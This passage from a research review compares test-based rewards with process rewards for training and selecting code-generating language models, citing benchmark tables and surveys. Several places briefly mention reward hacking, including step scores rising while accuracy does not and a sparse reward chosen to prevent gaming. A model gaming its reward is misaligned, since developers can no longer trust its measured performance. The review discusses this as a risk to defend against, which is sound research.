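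The study covers Python contest problems and algorithms without a value function, and the researchers did not tune the settings separately for each reward. In repair dialogues, Wang and colleagues got better results from reweighted tests than from the final result alone, so the finding may not hold in every setting.

### The case for test outcomes

Tests take little compute to run, and incorrect programs rarely pass good ones. Xu and colleagues write that the reward is reliable only when the tests are complete and their expected outputs trustworthy. Completion labels depend on the same tests, so they add no independent evidence about whether a program is correct.

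Completion labels add information about the policy, but PPO's value function already estimates the same quantity. If the reward for a step is the rise in the chance of success, and the final state is treated correctly, the extra rewards cannot change which policy is best, by Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem on reward shaping. They can only help training reach a good policy sooner or find solutions it would otherwise have missed. That could still matter a great deal, since real training stops long before it finds the best policy.

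Mutation labels, function tests and comparisons of runs add new evidence because they draw on a reference solution. But a fair baseline should be able to use that solution too. Running a correct program on new inputs produces as many reliable tests as developers want. For example, running the corrected `longest_run` on [1,2,3] and [1,1,1,2,2] could produce tests that catch bugs the original tests missed. Comparing EGCA with GRPO trained on a larger set of such tests would show whether locating the error is a better use of the reference solution than checking the result more thoroughly.

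### Where process rewards could still win in training

The pass-share study weakens the argument that models just need more frequent rewards, but it supports another argument for process rewards. Kumar and colleagues argue that once a model writes programs that run and have a sensible structure, the main obstacle is assigning credit to the right code. In their experiments, the benefit shrank steadily when tokens outside the first divergence shared the update, which suggests that precise location matters.

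Kumar and colleagues expect the method to become more useful as models improve, because more of the failures will be near misses, and to help weak models little. But a stronger model also fails less often, which leaves fewer programs to correct. They tested only a 6.7-billion-parameter policy and have not yet shown that the benefit grows.

Process rewards can also distinguish between attempts that all fail, as the line scores from Dai and colleagues do. Partial credit does this too, so the important question is whether programs closer to a correct one get higher scores. Researchers could test this directly with the measurement that Li and colleagues used, by checking whether an update based on line scores makes a known correct solution more likely. The existing evidence is indirect and mixed. Line scores helped the policy solve more of its training problems within 30 attempts but hardly changed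 its results on hard test problems.

Hints can also help a model learn from problems on which every attempt fails. Ouyang and colleagues gave their diffusion models hints during training and found that moderate ones, particularly those based on a program's syntax tree, improved learning when rewards were low. StepCoder's partly written solutions serve a similar purpose. Both approaches make a correct program easier to reach, so an ordinary test reward can provide the learning signal.

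### Choosing a program when tests cannot run

A trained scorer is most clearly useful when a system cannot run the candidate programs or has no tests for them. Choosing the program with the highest model confidence requires no trained scorer, but it works poorly. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on LiveCodeBench, this method did worse than no selection for three of the four weaker models, while FunPRM improved on no selection for all four.

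Much of this benefit is available without step scores. *Keep the Lineages Alive* used AceCodeRM-7B, an outcome reward model, to choose among 16 programs for each problem. The table compares this method with selection by the code-generating model's confidence. The last column shows the best result any scorer could achieve.

| Model and benchmark | Own confidence (%) | Outcome reward model (%) | At least one correct program (%) |
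|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5, HumanEval | 41.5 | 56.1 | 59.8 |
| LLaDA-1.5, MBPP | 40.9 | 50.6 | 58.7 |
| Dream-7B, HumanEval | 48.2 | 67.1 | 75.0 |
| Dream-7B, MBPP | 58.1 | 62.0 | 70.8 |

The outcome model added 4 to 19 points, whereas step scorers have typically beaten outcome scorers by only 1 to 3 points. A perfect scorer could add only another 4 to 9 points. The researchers did not check whether AceCodeRM's training data overlapped with the benchmarks, so its scores may be somewhat too high.

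Few outside researchers can test whether a step scorer would do better, because few step scorers are public. In September 2026, *Keep the Lineages Alive* identified two code PRMs, CodePRM and SWE-Shepherd, but neither met its requirements. Both lacked a declared licence, CodePRM came as two small add-ons to a language model, and SWE-Shepherd scores the actions of agents working in repositories. The paper did find three families of outcome reward models for code with open licences.

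Their list omits Skywork-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues had used to score lines of code, so the search may have missed other models. Still, the list shows how hard independent replication is. Dai and colleagues trained on private problems, and one of their two models was also private. Ye and colleagues say the use of a closed model prevented them from comparing the two methods directly.

### Guiding a search

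Step scores fit more naturally into search, because an outcome scorer cannot properly judge a half-written program. The system can run tests at each stage, but it must first complete every partial program.

*Keep the Lineages Alive* tried a PRM trained on mathematics because no suitable code PRM was available. The system develops 16 partial programs at once, and when a few score much higher than the rest, it copies those and drops some of the others. When the mathematics PRM scored the programs, at least one program was correct for 63.4 percent of HumanEval problems and 60.4 percent of MBPP problems, compared with 59.8 and 58.7 percent when the score was LLaDA-1.5's own confidence.

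This would be a gain of about six HumanEval problems and eight MBPP problems from a scorer trained for a different subject. However, the table with the PRM results does not name the base model; the figures fit LLaDA-1.5. The two versions also update their scores differently, and the PRM requires extra computation. The result suggests that a code PRM might be useful here, but a convincing test would compare it with using the same computation to generate more programs.

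### Tests first, process rewards second

The survey by Masud and colleagues recommends process rewards only as a supplement to tests. It advises developers to score steps no more finely than they can check reliably, and to avoid weighted sums in which good step scores can make up for failed tests.

Dai and colleagues follow this advice, since their weights ensure that a failed program always earns less than a correct one. Ye and colleagues do not, because their PPO reward leaves out the test result. The survey ran no experiments, so its advice is based on published practice and reasoning about known failures rather than a controlled comparison.

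Masud and colleagues also propose reporting standards to make future comparisons easier to interpret. Under these standards, researchers would report how well the process reward's ranking of programs agrees with the test results, and watch for the reward rising during training while accuracy does not. They would also show how the results change with the weight given to each part of the reward, and measure each part's effect on the final task.

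Published accounts of model training mostly describe rewards based on tests. Amazon trained Rufus-Air with a binary reward. Xiaomi trained MiMo with partial credit weighted by the difficulty of the tests, according to Li and colleagues. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes DeepCoder-14B as using a sparse outcome reward to prevent reward hacking. ByteDance researchers reported gains from scoring individual lines of code in an experimental comparison, but this does not establish that the company uses the method in its products. These accounts also do not show which rewards the developers of the strongest closed models use.
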